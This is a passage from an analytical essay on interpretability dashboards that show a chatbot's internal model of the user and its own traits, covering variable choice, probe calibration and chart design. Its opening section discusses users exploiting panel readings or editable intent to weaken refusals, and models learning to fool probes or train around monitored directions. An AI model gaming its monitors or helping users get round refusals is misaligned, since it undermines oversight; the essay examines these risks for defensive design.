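Both adversarial worries in the 2023 essay depend on how closely the readings are tied to behavior. A user who seeks harmful output and is refused learns only that the attempt failed, but a percentage on a panel could show whether each new wording came closer to working. Viégas and Wattenberg accept this risk, much as people accept that a speedometer tempts some drivers to speed.

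The speedometer analogy fits a dashboard that only displays the chatbot's internal model, not one that also lets users change it. In the models that Holmov and colleagues studied, the intent that the chatbot attributed to the user affected refusals. If users could edit that intent, they could weaken a safeguard without rewording their request. A provider can avoid this by letting users edit attributes such as age but only view intent, or by hiding intent from them.

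A system could also learn to fool the software that reads it, or trick people into describing what the panel shows. In reply, Viégas and Wattenberg propose a norm against telling a robot its own emotions, which would help people keep their information advantage over the system. If a user types "your panel says you're hostile", the reading becomes part of the text that the network processes.

The norm can't stop the readings from influencing the network through training, so it matters whether the network uses what the probe reads. In the homework example, training a network to lower its "child" reading could reduce the second activation without changing the replies. If the replies depended on the direction the probe reads, it would be harder to change the reading without changing behavior. But further training could also make the network rely on a different direction, so developers would have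 to repeat the steering tests after each round.

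## Which variables to show

A panel has room for perhaps a dozen readings, but a network holds far more. Researchers have found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude and trained a decoder on 80 attributes of users, and neither list is complete. Viégas and Wattenberg predicted in 2023 that choosing what to display would be the most important decision in dashboard design. They thought only extensive experimentation could show which readings help people, and prototypes have so far tried only a few sets.

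### True, necessary and kind

Viégas and Wattenberg suggest choosing which features of the user model to show by asking three questions that an old saying recommends before speaking: is it true, is it necessary, and is it kind? They don't explain how to apply these questions, and each needs some interpretation.

A dashboard reading should count as true if it matches what the network represents, even if it is wrong about the person. A man whom TalkTuner classified as female needed to see that reading, because it could explain why the chatbot offered him dresses. A reading meets this standard if there is good evidence of the match, and preferably also evidence that the representation affects the replies.

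If "necessary" means relevant to the task, a dashboard would show gender for clothing advice but not for long division. But relevance is a poor guide to bias, because bias often consists of something irrelevant affecting the answer. For example, a traveler's social class has no bearing on whether an airline flies direct to Hawaii, so the dashboard would leave it out, yet steering LLaMa2Chat's representation of the user's class changed its answer about the flights.

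A better dashboard would show the variables that are changing the answer. Software could suppress each attribute one at a time, regenerate the reply and check which suppressions changed it substantially. Testing twelve attributes would require twelve extra replies per turn, so a designer would more likely run this test in advance on typical questions.

Kindness matters most on the user panel. Viégas and Wattenberg expect that a coding assistant's estimate of a programmer's skill, even if accurate, would reassure some people and insult others. They also want safety-related readings to get special attention. Safety can conflict with kindness, because people may need to know that the chatbot's model of them is unfavorable even though telling them is unkind.

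### What the prototypes show, and why

| Interface | Variables | Reason for choosing them |
|---|---|---|
| TalkTuner, 2024 | Age, gender, education, socioeconomic status | Culturally central, and they influence decisions such as hiring, loans and insurance |
| MIT, 2025 | Empathy, sociality, encouragement, funniness, formality | Traits people might want in a chatbot |
| | Sycophancy, hallucination, toxicity | Safety |
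| MIT, 2026 | Empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy | Psychological safety, especially with companion chatbots |
| | Sophistication, roboticness | Style |

Chen and colleagues chose sensitive attributes because they wanted to study bias. This makes TalkTuner good at exposing stereotypes, but it isn't a reason to show the same four attributes on every chatbot's dashboard. The user's expertise, for example, might affect more answers than their gender.

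Karny and colleagues limited their 2026 interface to six traits to avoid overwhelming people, who had to follow how all six shifted during a conversation. Even six traits put twelve labels on the screen, because each was shown with its opposite. The limit was a judgment, since the study didn't compare panels of different sizes.

The 2025 interface showed a hallucination score even though that score had performed poorly in validation. Karny and colleagues considered the scores accurate enough for their study, but by the criterion of truth, a public dashboard should leave the hallucination score out. Many users would want a warning about invented facts more than any other reading, so they would be especially likely to rely on "truthful, 80%".

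In the 2025 study, 80 participants each designed a chatbot for emotional support, and none of their designs produced a toxicity score above zero. A reading that rarely changes can still be useful, but it may work better as a warning that appears when needed, like a car's oil light, than as a permanent gauge.

### A medical question

Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a 53-year-old in London would want to know if a chatbot was giving her advice meant for a teenager in Cleveland, and that this matters more when the stakes are higher. Suppose she asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee while she is on blood pressure tablets. A designer is considering five variables:

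| Variable | True? | Necessary? | Kind? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Doubtful unless she states it | Yes, the risks rise with age | Usually | Show |
| Country | Needs a reading of where she lives | Yes, for drug names and emergency numbers | Yes | Show |
| Estimated education | Doubtful | Yes, if it changes what the answer includes | Often not | Show on request |
| Negative judgment of her | Needs testing | Yes, if the chatbot withholds help | No | Warn above a threshold |
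| Fiction mode | Needs testing | Only if it switches on | Yes | Show when it switches on |

Age and country are worth showing if the readings are reliable. The user can state both, then check on the dashboard that the chatbot has registered them. The country shown must be the one where the user lives. Researchers have read nationality from activations, but a French woman who lives in London needs the British emergency number.

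It is harder to decide how to show education. Chen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that chatbots may give worse answers to people who seem less educated. If the chatbot leaves out a warning about her kidneys because of this, she needs to know. But "education: some schooling" could insult her, and education has been inferred poorly from real conversations. The panel could instead show "answer: simplified" and reveal the assumption about her education if she clicks on it. She could then ask for the full answer without arguing about her schooling. The label would have to make clear that facts are missing as well as that the wording is simpler, or she would think only the style had changed.

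A negative judgment of the user matters if it changes how the chatbot answers, for example if the chatbot suspects she wants to misuse painkillers and becomes evasive. Showing her that suspicion would be unkind, but she can't respond to it if she doesn't know about it. None of the three prototypes measures this judgment, so a designer would first have to find it in the network and test it.

The panel should show fiction mode only when it is on. If it displayed "nonfiction" the rest of the time, a user might take that as a sign that an answer was correct, when it would only mean that the chatbot wasn't telling a story.

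The five candidate variables also leave out what a pharmacist would ask about first, such as kidney disease, stomach ulcers and the name of the tablets. For this question, it matters more whether the network represents those facts than what its estimate of her education is.

### Gender, class and skill

Viégas and Wattenberg use gender as their example of information that can be useful but undesirable to show. Gender is directly relevant to some requests, but inferring it automatically causes many problems. They included it in their 2023 mock-up anyway, to provoke discussion.

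A technical problem can determine what a panel implies about people. In TalkTuner, Chen and colleagues dropped the non-binary value for gender because of faulty training data. They note that the system can still represent someone as neither male nor female, or as strongly both, because it has a separate probe for each. But low readings on both probes could also mean that the user has given no clue about their gender, and the panel would look the same in either case. Some participants asked for a non-binary value and for ethnicity to be included.

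Leaving out a reading that doesn't work was right, but showing only "male" and "female" suggests that everyone is one or the other. A designer could remove gender altogether, or say on the panel that the software can't recognize non-binary users.

Correcting a dashboard's estimate of socioeconomic status can be as awkward as seeing it. To get affordable suggestions, a user may have to tell the chatbot that they are lower class, which one participant expected to find uncomfortable. A "low budget" setting for a trip would be easier to choose and closer to what the user wants. For a programmer, a "beginner-level explanations" setting could replace an estimate of skill. However, if the network's estimate of class also changes its tone or legal advice, a budget setting won't reveal that.

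The main argument against leaving all three attributes off the panel, as a cautious designer might, is that hiding an inference doesn't remove it. The man who was offered dresses, for example, would have been offered them without a panel too. One TalkTuner participant said that if the chatbot was going to model her anyway, she wanted the model to be visible and adjustable.

The argument is sound for inferences that the network makes anyway. But TalkTuner takes a reading by appending a sentence, and that sentence may prompt the inference. If so, leaving the reading off the panel would also remove the inference.

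Reading an attribute also turns it into information that other people can use. The activations behind a reply are thousands of unlabelled numbers, which the provider has little reason to keep. But a company can store or sell a record such as "Socioeconomic status: lower", and anyone looking at the screen can read it. Three TalkTuner participants worried that advertisers might use their demographic information. The argument therefore supports showing a sensitive reading if it affects the answers, the user alone can see it and the provider doesn't keep it. If a sensitive attribute doesn't affect the answers, it is better not to compute the reading.

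### How people react to inferences about themselves

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to judge inferences drawn from their own chat histories. Their tool, the Reflective Layer, uses a language model to extract facts from a person's messages and then infer things the person never stated. For example, it might infer from a request for help with a sick-leave note that the writer feels pressure to work while ill. The tool gives each inference a confidence score and a sensitivity score, and links it to the messages it was based on.

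The inferences fell into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behavior, relationships and goals. In each category, participants picked one inference that stood out, and the tool added the most sensitive of the rest. One participant had only one inference about relationships, which left 215 in total. Participants rated each inference from 1 to 5 on several scales, including accuracy, usefulness, intrusiveness, surprise and comfort.

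They were more curious than upset. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and average comfort was about 4 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort depended heavily on whether an inference was both intrusive and surprising:

| Participants' rating of the inference | Number | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest on both intrusiveness and surprise | 82 | 4.82 |
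| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

The study gives some support to all three of Viégas and Wattenberg's criteria. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences that they considered wrong. Truth alone isn't enough, because they were also uncomfortable with 15 that they considered accurate, on subjects such as gender identity and unpublished research. Participants thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences weren't useful for the system to know, so those failed the necessity criterion. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

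The criteria don't include surprise, but users' surprise at a reading suggests that a panel should show where the reading came from. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool recorded a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Such errors were easy to understand because the tool linked to the message. A probe produces a number without a link, but a dashboard could take a new reading after each message and show which message changed the reading most.

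Participants' comfort with access to an inference depended more on who would use it than on any other factor. Average comfort was 3.75 for the AI platform using an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the user's behalf. Even the nine participants most concerned about privacy gave the platform an average of 3.56. Each recipient was paired with its own purpose, so the effect of the recipient can't be separated from the effect of the purpose.

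These figures come from a small sample of Americans who were mostly young and very familiar with AI. A separate program made the inferences from chat logs, and ChatGPT may not represent the same things internally. People might also react differently to a reading shown during a conversation about their marriage than to one they examine in a research session.

### Defaults and opt-outs

Participants were most comfortable letting the platform use inferences about their interests (4.17) and least comfortable with inferences about their relationships (3.11). A dashboard could therefore show interests by default and show relationships only when the user clicks to see them. Monteiro and colleagues advise against banning whole categories of inference, because reactions varied widely within each category.

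They also argue that a single opt-out, which most chatbots offer, doesn't match people's objections. Someone who finds an inference wrong wants to correct or delete it, while someone who finds it accurate but private may want to keep it and restrict who can use it. A fact that mattered for one task should expire afterwards, and many participants wanted to approve any transfer to a third party. An opt-out would meet some of these wishes, but it would also remove inferences that people find useful. Asking users about every inference would respect these differences but soon become tiresome.

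Opting out on a dashboard is also unreliable because an inference in the model's activations can form again in the next conversation. By contrast, the Reflective Layer's inferences are text, which a provider could delete permanently. Turning off the dashboard's panel only hides an inference, and steering a network toward "no information" has sometimes made its replies more stereotyped. A provider could honestly offer separate switches for "don't show", "don't store" and "don't share", but it should offer "don't use" only for attributes where tests show that the switch works.

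### Warning lights and speed limits

Viégas and Wattenberg want a warning for when a chatbot judges the user negatively. Such a warning needs a threshold, which is hard to set when the event is rare. Suppose that a chatbot becomes hostile in 1 of every 1,000 turns, and that a warning light catches 90% of these turns but also comes on in 2% of ordinary ones. In 1,000 turns it would give about 0.9 correct warnings and 20 false ones, so only about 4% of its warnings would be right, and people would soon ignore it. For half the warnings to be right, the light could come on in only about 0.09% of ordinary turns.

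Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real cases, so the best setting depends on how much harm each error would do. A false warning about flattery distracts the user for a moment, but a missed warning could do much more harm if the user is in a mental health crisis. Using one threshold for all users and traits would therefore be a mistake.

The 2025 article raises the question of what the equivalent of a speed limit would be for AI, and Viégas and Wattenberg hope that some measures will be useful in many settings and lead to standards and policies. But unlike miles per hour, the MIT percentages depend on the model and on the tests used to set the scale, so two chatbots that both show "toxic, 40%" could insult people at very different rates.

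A regulator could avoid this problem by setting the limit on the chatbot's behavior, such as no more than one insulting reply in 10,000. Each provider would have to find the reading at which its own model reaches that rate, and do so again for every new version.

Karny and colleagues propose a standard label that discloses each chatbot's traits, much like a nutrition label on food. People could consult it during a conversation, and the researchers expect users would learn to interpret it over time. If the scores were comparable, the label could also help someone choose between two chatbots before starting a conversation. It wouldn't replace a live warning, since a chatbot that is usually respectful can still turn hostile.

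### Panels for particular tasks

The user model and the system model are useful in most conversations, but some tasks need other variables. Viégas and Wattenberg suggest showing the programming language and preferred style for a coding assistant, and the genres the system is working with and how far the melody modulates for a musician composing melodies. If a programmer's code keeps failing, a display reading "language: Python 2" could show why. Variables like these may be a better place to start than demographics, because they are seldom hurtful to see and the user can often check them against the output.

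A chatbot that helps with code, music and medical questions would need a panel that changes with the conversation. Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that such a panel could also show a normally unimportant variable when it changes suddenly. The 2026 MIT interface has a simple version of this. After each turn, it displays the history of the trait whose score has changed most since the previous turn.

This rule always selects something, even when no change matters, and it can miss a slow change. If romanticness rises by 0.05 in each of twelve turns, it gains 0.60, but the rule will select a trait that moves up and down by 0.10 ahead of it every time. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that looking only at the two most recent turns is a limitation. A panel could reserve one or two places for safety variables, so that they stay visible whatever the topic and however much other traits change.

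### A user model built over months

Huang and colleagues extend the idea to what an assistant has learned about someone over months or years. Their proposed application, Latent Mirror, would let people inspect and change this long-term user model. In their example, a user notices that the assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and shorter walking routes, and asks why. Latent Mirror searches the history and the network's internal features, and finds that the assistant may have inferred a chronic health condition from a symptom the user mentioned once. The user can suppress the inference and compare the assistant's suggestions with and without it.

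No one has built Latent Mirror, but a participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study similarly complained that the system treated something she had mentioned once as a "core memory". The comparison step is useful because it tests whether the suspected inference led to the recipes. If the suggestions stayed the same, the user would know to look for another cause.

The proposal is vague about where the long-term model would be stored. Today's chatbots keep text between conversations, not activations, and the network rereads that text each time. If the old message about the symptom remains in that text, the network could infer the condition again as soon as the suppression ends. Latent Mirror would therefore have to edit the stored text as well as the activations.

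If the panel shows "chronic heart condition", some people will take it for a diagnosis. The wording "The assistant is acting as if you have a heart condition" is closer to what the evidence supports.

Huang and colleagues warn that a provider or anyone else with access to such a model could use it to target advertisements and tailor messages very precisely. They say these interfaces should respect users' rights to see, correct, erase and transfer their personal data. A provider can show and correct a reading fairly easily, but it is harder to guarantee that the reading has been erased, for the same reason that suppression may not last.

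### Who should choose

The 2026 MIT interface classes "romantic" as a potentially harmful trait, along with "toxic" and "sycophantic". That makes sense for a lonely teenager becoming attached to a chatbot, but for a novelist who wants help with a love scene, a high score means the chatbot is doing what the novelist asked. Someone has to decide which variables to show and which to treat as warnings.

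Providers can best build the readings, because they have the activations and can test each new model. They also have reasons to choose readings that make them look good. A company whose users enjoy being agreed with may not want to show a sycophancy score, and a company that sells advertising may not want to show users what it has inferred about their income.

In the 2023 mock-up, users choose which parts of the two models to display. They know what they are trying to do and what they would rather not see, but they can't ask for a variable they have never heard of. The people who most need a warning about flattery, especially children, may also be the least likely to turn it on.

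A regulator could require providers to show readings they would prefer to omit, and could make those readings comparable between products. But no one has yet shown at what score any of the MIT traits predicts harm, so a list of required readings written now might lock in the wrong ones. Providers would then have a reason to train their models to score well on those readings.

Regulators and users could share the decision. A regulator could first require providers to publish how they tested each reading, and later require a short list of safety warnings that have passed independent tests. Users could choose everything else, with sensitive attributes available on request. The novelist could then turn off the romance warning for one project, but it would stay on for a child's account.

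## How a reading and its uncertainty are drawn

A user who sees "adult, 70%" will probably take it to mean a 70% chance that the chatbot models them as an adult. That interpretation would be justified only if someone had tested the percentages on many conversations. For TalkTuner, Chen and colleagues report how often the probes are right, but not whether readings of 70% are right about 70% of the time. The percentages on the MIT charts aren't probabilities.

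### What a displayed percentage means

TalkTuner's panel shows the output of a linear probe as a percentage and presents it as the chatbot's confidence. On the MIT charts, a pop-up gives each trait's "percentage of activation", which compares the trait's score with an extreme from synthetic tests.

TalkTuner also shows a percentage for a value that the user has pinned. A designer could leave the percentage off so that people don't mistake the setting for an estimate.

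TalkTuner's estimates are also hard to compare with each other, because each value of an attribute has its own probe. Suppose the four age probes give these outputs:

| Value | Probe's output | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 0.30 | 20% |
| Adolescent | 0.62 | 41% |
| Adult | 0.55 | 36% |
| Older adult | 0.05 | 3% |

The outputs add up to 1.52. To avoid overwhelming people, TalkTuner shows only the top label by default and puts the others in a dropdown menu. The panel would show "adolescent, 62%", and a user who didn't open the menu wouldn't know that "adult" was only 7 points behind.

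The last column shows each output as a share of the total. The shares add up to 100% and make the near tie obvious, but they only look like probabilities. If every output were a tenth as large, the shares would be the same, even though all four probes would then indicate that their labels don't apply.

A probe's output also depends on how common each group was in its training data. About a quarter of TalkTuner's synthetic age conversations had a child as the user. Suppose the "child" probe is well calibrated for that mix and outputs 50% for a new conversation. The odds that the user was a child were 1 to 3 before the conversation and are now 1 to 1, so the evidence has tripled them. If only 2% of a chatbot's real users are children, the odds start at 2 to 98 and the same evidence raises them to 6 to 98. The panel would show "child, 50%" when the right figure was about 6%.

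### Where the uncertainty comes from

An uncertain or wrong reading can have several causes:

- **The network is undecided about the user.** Someone who asks for help with fractions could be a child or a parent, and the activations may lie between the two groups.
- **The probe misreads the network.** The network may clearly represent the user as an adult, but the probe's weights may be slightly off.
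- **The conversation is unfamiliar.** The probe may have learned from chats about school and travel, and the user has pasted in a legal contract.

If the uncertainty is in the network itself, telling the chatbot the user's age should reduce it. If the probe is misreading the network, telling the chatbot may not change the reading, and the user would do better to judge from the replies.

Viégas and Wattenberg are interested in the network's own uncertainty. They suggest telling users in real time when the system may be confused about whether it is talking to an adult or a child, so that they know to clarify. If a panel gave this alert whenever the probe was unreliable, users would try to correct mistakes the chatbot hadn't made.

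Researchers could estimate the probe's error by training several probes on different samples of the conversations. If all of them give about 55%, the activations are probably ambiguous. If one gives 20% and another 90%, the reading depends on which conversations were sampled. The error from sampling is probably small in TalkTuner, because Chen and colleagues found that accuracy roughly levelled off after 300 to 500 synthetic conversations per value, and they had at least 1,000. But probes trained on the same kind of synthetic data share its faults, so they can give similar readings that are all wrong for real people.

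Unfamiliar conversations are a bigger problem because a linear probe doesn't become less confident when a conversation is unlike its training data. For example, if the training activations for the earlier two-number probe, with weights 1 and −1, were all between 0 and 4, a strange conversation with activations (9, 2) would still get a reading of σ(7), or 99.9%. The software could measure how far new activations are from the training data and show no reading when the distance is too large.

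### Testing whether the percentages are right

A reliability diagram shows whether a panel's percentages are calibrated probabilities. A researcher collects readings for people whose attributes are known, sorts the readings into bins by percentage, and plots the share of correct readings in each bin against the bin's average percentage. If the readings are well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the panel is overconfident.

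Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarizes the diagram in one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |c_b − p_b|

Here, n_b is the number of readings in bin b, N is the total number of readings, c_b is the share of the bin's readings that were correct, and p_b is the average percentage shown. Suppose a researcher has 100 readings of age:

| Readings in the bin | Average shown | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
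| 40 | 95% | 75% | 0.20 |
| 40 | 75% | 70% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 55% | 60% | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.11, so the percentages are off by 11 points on average. Most of the error comes from the readings that look most certain, which people are also most likely to believe.

A panel can have a low ECE without being informative. If 90% of users are adults, a panel that always shows "adult, 90%" has an ECE of zero, even though it doesn't distinguish one user from another. Measuring ECE also takes a lot of data. If a bin contains 100 independent readings and 80 are correct, the true share could easily be 8 points higher or lower. TalkTuner's study had 19 participants, far too few to measure ECE reliably.

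Evidence from other uses of probes is mixed. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that judge whether medical statements are correct. The probes were good at ranking correct statements above incorrect ones, but their average expected calibration error (ECE) across 16 combinations of language model and writing style was 0.341. For one model, the best cutoff for separating correct from incorrect statements ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. A warning light with a fixed threshold would therefore work for some users but not for others who phrased things differently.

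Platt scaling can improve the raw outputs. It replaces the probe's σ(z), where z is the weighted sum of the activations, with σ(az + b), with a and b fitted to a separate set of labelled examples. The "college and beyond" probe in the earlier example had z = 2.3, which gave 91%. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the panel would show 76%. In the medical study, Platt scaling reduced the average ECE to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which can fit a more irregular curve, only reduced it to 0.234, probably because there were too few examples. Even with Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations stayed above 0.05, the conventional limit for good calibration.

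Probes can do much better than this. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe predicted whether a language model's forecasts would be correct. Its ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the probabilities in the model's answers, which were too high when above 50%. The two were about equally good at telling correct forecasts from incorrect ones, so the probe's advantage was better calibration. The probe's ECE was still only 0.064 on questions from Sky Sports, a source outside its training data.

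Simple probes also seem to be a good choice for calibration. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several kinds of probe on five open models, with 600 training examples per subject area. Logistic regression, the method behind TalkTuner's probes, was the best calibrated at predicting whether an answer was correct. Small neural networks had larger calibration errors in every area, which the paper attributes mainly to overfitting.

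These studies all predict whether a statement or answer is correct. A dashboard's designer also has to decide what counts as a correct reading. Calibrating the panel against users' true gender would make it less accurate about what the chatbot assumes, even though it would predict their gender better. The designer should instead calibrate it against the chatbot's behavior, so that when the panel shows "female, 80%", the replies treat the user as a woman about 80% of the time. Choi and colleagues infer the chatbot's belief from its later answers, which is a first step toward testing this.

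### Ways to show the uncertainty

The four age outputs in the example (0.30, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.05) could appear on a panel in several ways:

| Display | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Top label | Adolescent, 62% |
| All values | Child 30%, adolescent 62%, adult 55%, older adult 5% |
| Words | Possibly a teenager, possibly an adult |
| Prediction set | Adolescent or adult |
| Unknown state | Age: unclear |
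| No reading | Nothing |

Showing all values is the most complete option, but it takes four lines for one attribute, and outputs that add up to 152% will confuse people. A simple compromise is to show the second value only when it is close to the first.

Words take less space but mean different things to different people. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues found that people who read sentences from the UN climate panel's reports took phrases such as "very likely" to mean less extreme probabilities than the panel intended. Adding numbers next to the words helped. On a dashboard, "probably an adult (about 8 in 10)" would be clearer than either part alone, if the number is calibrated.

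A prediction set, such as "adolescent or adult", lists every value that the software can't rule out. Conformal prediction chooses the set so that it contains the right value at least, say, 90% of the time. The designer takes 99 labelled conversations, subtracts the probe's output for the correct value from 1 in each, and finds the 90th smallest result. If that is 0.50, the panel lists every value with an output of at least 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. In the example, these are adolescent and adult. This method works even if the probe's outputs aren't calibrated.

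The 90% holds only if new conversations are like the labelled ones, so it may not hold for unfamiliar ones. It is also an average, so the sets could contain the right value for 95% of men and 85% of women. This is a realistic concern because TalkTuner was less accurate for women. There is some evidence that people can use such sets. In a 2024 experiment by Jesse Cresswell and colleagues, people classified images and text more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often.

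TalkTuner shows every attribute as "unknown" before the conversation starts. A cautious design would also show "unknown" whenever the evidence was too weak. But the label could mean either that the chatbot has no estimate of, say, the user's age or that the software can't read the estimate. A user who assumes the chatbot has no estimate may think its replies don't depend on their age. If the software can tell the two cases apart, "The chatbot seems undecided" and "no reliable reading" would be better labels.

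Intervals suit trait scores better than they suit probabilities, because "62%, give or take 15%" is hard to interpret when the 62% already expresses uncertainty. Results from the 2025 MIT validation give a rough idea of how wide the intervals would be. Karny and colleagues tested each trait with system prompts written for five levels. If all levels are equally common, their standard deviation is 1.41, and estimating the level from the score leaves a typical error of 1.41 × √(1 − R²). For a trait with an R² of 0.90, the best in that study, the typical error is 0.45, so an interval extending two typical errors each way is about ±0.9 levels. For hallucination, with an R² of 0.34, the interval is ±2.3 levels, which covers almost the whole scale.

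The chart drew both scores the same way, so users couldn't tell that one was much less reliable. One participant wrote that they had asked for honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot didn't prioritize it, and then received false information. The chart may have been right in that case, but the validation gave little reason to rely on it.

If a designer does use intervals, how they are drawn affects how people read them. In 2012, George Newman and Brian Scholl showed that when a bar represents an average, people think values inside the bar are more likely than values the same distance beyond its end. A dot with a line through it avoids this bias. Showing uncertainty as countable marks can also help. In 2016, Matthew Kay and colleagues found that people estimated their chances of catching a bus more consistently from a few dots, each standing for an equally likely arrival time, than from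 a smooth curve.

### How people use confidence

Showing people a system's confidence doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, people predicted strangers' incomes with help from an AI. Seeing the AI's confidence in each prediction helped them decide when to trust it, but their final predictions were no more accurate. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimate how often language models' answers are correct, and that longer explanations make people more confident in those answers even when accuracy stays the same.

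People may also mistake a dashboard's confidence about the user for confidence in the chatbot's answers. "Adult, 95%" describes the chatbot's model of the user and has no bearing on whether its answer about mortgages is right. One participant in the TalkTuner study said they trusted the chatbot more when its model of them was correct. This makes some sense for personal advice, where a wrong user model can spoil the answer, but much less for a question about history.

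A chart can also increase trust without improving understanding. The chart in the 2025 MIT study showed percentages without error bars. People who saw it trusted their chatbot more than people who didn't (5.60 compared with 5.13 on a seven-point scale), but they felt no better able to predict its behavior.

### Showing unstable readings

Viégas and Wattenberg use the example of flickering cars on a Tesla's screen to argue that a model's instability makes it more important to display. They say people assume that something like a user's gender stays fixed, while a chatbot may switch from one value to another in the middle of a conversation, which a steady display would hide.

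The argument works best for the user model. A Tesla driver can see through the windshield that the other cars aren't moving, so the flicker must come from the software. Similarly, users know their own age and can see that a jump from "adult" to "child" is a mistake. Three TalkTuner participants noticed that the chatbot's model of them changed often and lost information they had given at the start. But users can't check a sycophancy score this way, so when it jumps, they can't tell whether the chatbot has changed or the reading is noisy.

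The flicker on a Tesla's screen comes from the same software that builds the car's picture of the road. On a chatbot's dashboard, the probe's reading may flicker even when the network's representation is steady. Users would then learn to distrust the chatbot because of a fault in the dashboard. A designer should therefore check whether the chatbot's replies change along with an unstable reading before displaying it.

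### Gauges, lights and bars

Viégas and Wattenberg expect the best displays to be old-fashioned, like the lights on a coffeemaker, and call this a "steampunk" approach. If the important information is a yes or no, or a single number, designers don't need to invent anything new. A light can show whether the chatbot is writing fiction, which no facial expression would convey. Plain instruments also remind people that they are talking to a machine, which is easy to forget when it writes like a person.

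Another advantage of gas gauges is that most have no numbers. The driver sees "empty", "full" and a few marks in between, and doesn't expect to know the amount to the nearest percent. A gauge for empathy could have marks for "low", "usual" and "high", with the usual range taken from ordinary conversations. These marks would be easier to interpret than a reading of 50% of a synthetic maximum, and they wouldn't depend on whether a score of zero is neutral.

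Lights and gauges don't work as well for an attribute with several values, such as age. TalkTuner shows a horizontal bar for the top value and puts the details in a menu that the user can open. This keeps the panel short, but someone who sees "adolescent, 62%" has no particular reason to open the menu, so it should open automatically when the top two percentages are close.

### The sunburst

Both MIT interfaces use a sunburst, a circular chart with two rings. The inner ring groups the traits as desirable, potentially harmful or neutral. In the outer ring, each trait is a wedge that extends farther from the center as its score increases. Hovering over a wedge opens a pop-up with the trait's name, description, percentage and opposite.

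Karny and colleagues give three reasons for choosing this chart over bars or a radar plot. People tend to pay more attention to the top of a list, whereas a circle spreads the traits evenly. The two rings show the categories and the scores together. The wedges also form an overall shape that people can take in at a glance, spiky for an extreme personality and smooth for a balanced one.

These ideas are reasonable, but the researchers don't cite perception research for them, and neither of their studies compared the sunburst with another chart. In experiments on simpler charts, published in 1984, the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill found that people compare values most accurately by judging positions along a common scale, as with bars that start from the same line. People were less accurate when comparing lengths without a shared starting line. The wedges of a sunburst start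 from the same circle but point in different directions, so users can't compare their ends along a common scale.

The wedges also get wider as they get longer. Suppose the outer ring starts at a radius of 1 and a full score reaches a radius of 2. A wedge at 100% is four times as long as one at 25%, but its area is (2² − 1²)/(1.25² − 1²) ≈ 5.3 times as large. People who judge by area will overestimate the difference between strong and weak traits.

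A more basic problem with the argument about shape is that a trait and its opposite can't both be above zero, so at least half of the wedges are always empty. The outline can be smooth all the way round only when every score is close to zero. A chatbot that is moderately empathetic, honest and respectful will produce a lopsided shape, even though most people would call it balanced.

In the 2026 interface, Karny and colleagues placed opposite labels as mirror images so that people could compare them directly. For example, "respectful" is just left of the top and "toxic" just right. But one label in each pair is always at zero, so there is nothing to compare. A marker on a line from "toxic" to "respectful" would give the same information, and six such lines would replace the twelve wedges. The layout also weakens the claim about bias, because a circle still has a top, and the toxicity labels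 are there. That may be a good choice for a safety display, but a list with toxicity first would do the same.

There is little evidence on how accurately people read the sunburst. One participant thought it showed "decent empathy" when the score was 0.08 out of 1. On a scale from −3 (confusing) to +3 (clear), participants rated the version with a static sunburst 1.15 on average, and the version that updated and had more panels 0.60. The chart does seem to convey some information about the traits, because people who saw it gave ratings closer to the trait scores than people who saw no chart. Six horizontal lines might have worked as well or better, which would be easy to test.

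### Red and green

The sunburst colors desirable traits green, potentially harmful ones red and neutral ones gray. This helps people who don't know whether a high score is good, but it also means they rely on the designers' judgment of each trait. "Empathetic" is green, although Karny and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be warm made them less reliable and more sycophantic. A long green wedge for empathy shouldn't reassure someone checking a medical answer.

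Showing "honest" in green is even riskier, because it makes it easier to mistake a lack of flattery for accuracy. Karny and colleagues (2026) warn that a provider could exploit this confusion by displaying less sycophancy than it measured, to make the chatbot's claims seem more trustworthy.

On a car's dashboard, a red light means something needs attention now. The inner ring of the sunburst always has a red sector, even when the toxicity score is zero. People who see a red sector in every conversation will get used to it. A panel could keep all its readings in a neutral color and turn one red only when it passes a tested threshold.

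About one man in twelve has trouble telling red from green. Karny and colleagues say they chose colors with enough contrast for people with color vision deficiencies, but a red and a green can both stand out from the background and still look alike to them. Their 2025 chart also puts desirable traits on the left and harmful ones on the right, so color isn't the only cue. Blue and orange would be safer, and a warning should also have a word or a symbol.

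### Faces and avatars

Viégas and Wattenberg think it would probably be a mistake to show a chatbot's state with human-like pictures, because a picture implies more than the designer knows. A smiling face next to "empathetic, 50%" suggests that the chatbot is pleased or fond of the user, but the score only shows where its activations lie between those for warm and cold replies. Research on human-like interfaces has found both good and bad effects, and people differ in how they react.

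They expect the problem to be worse for the user model. A panel with the words "adult, college-educated" shows two readings. A cartoon of the same person also needs a gender, a skin color, a hairstyle and clothes, even if the software has no readings for them. The user could reasonably think the chatbot had inferred all of these, and might be offended by a detail that came from the illustrator.

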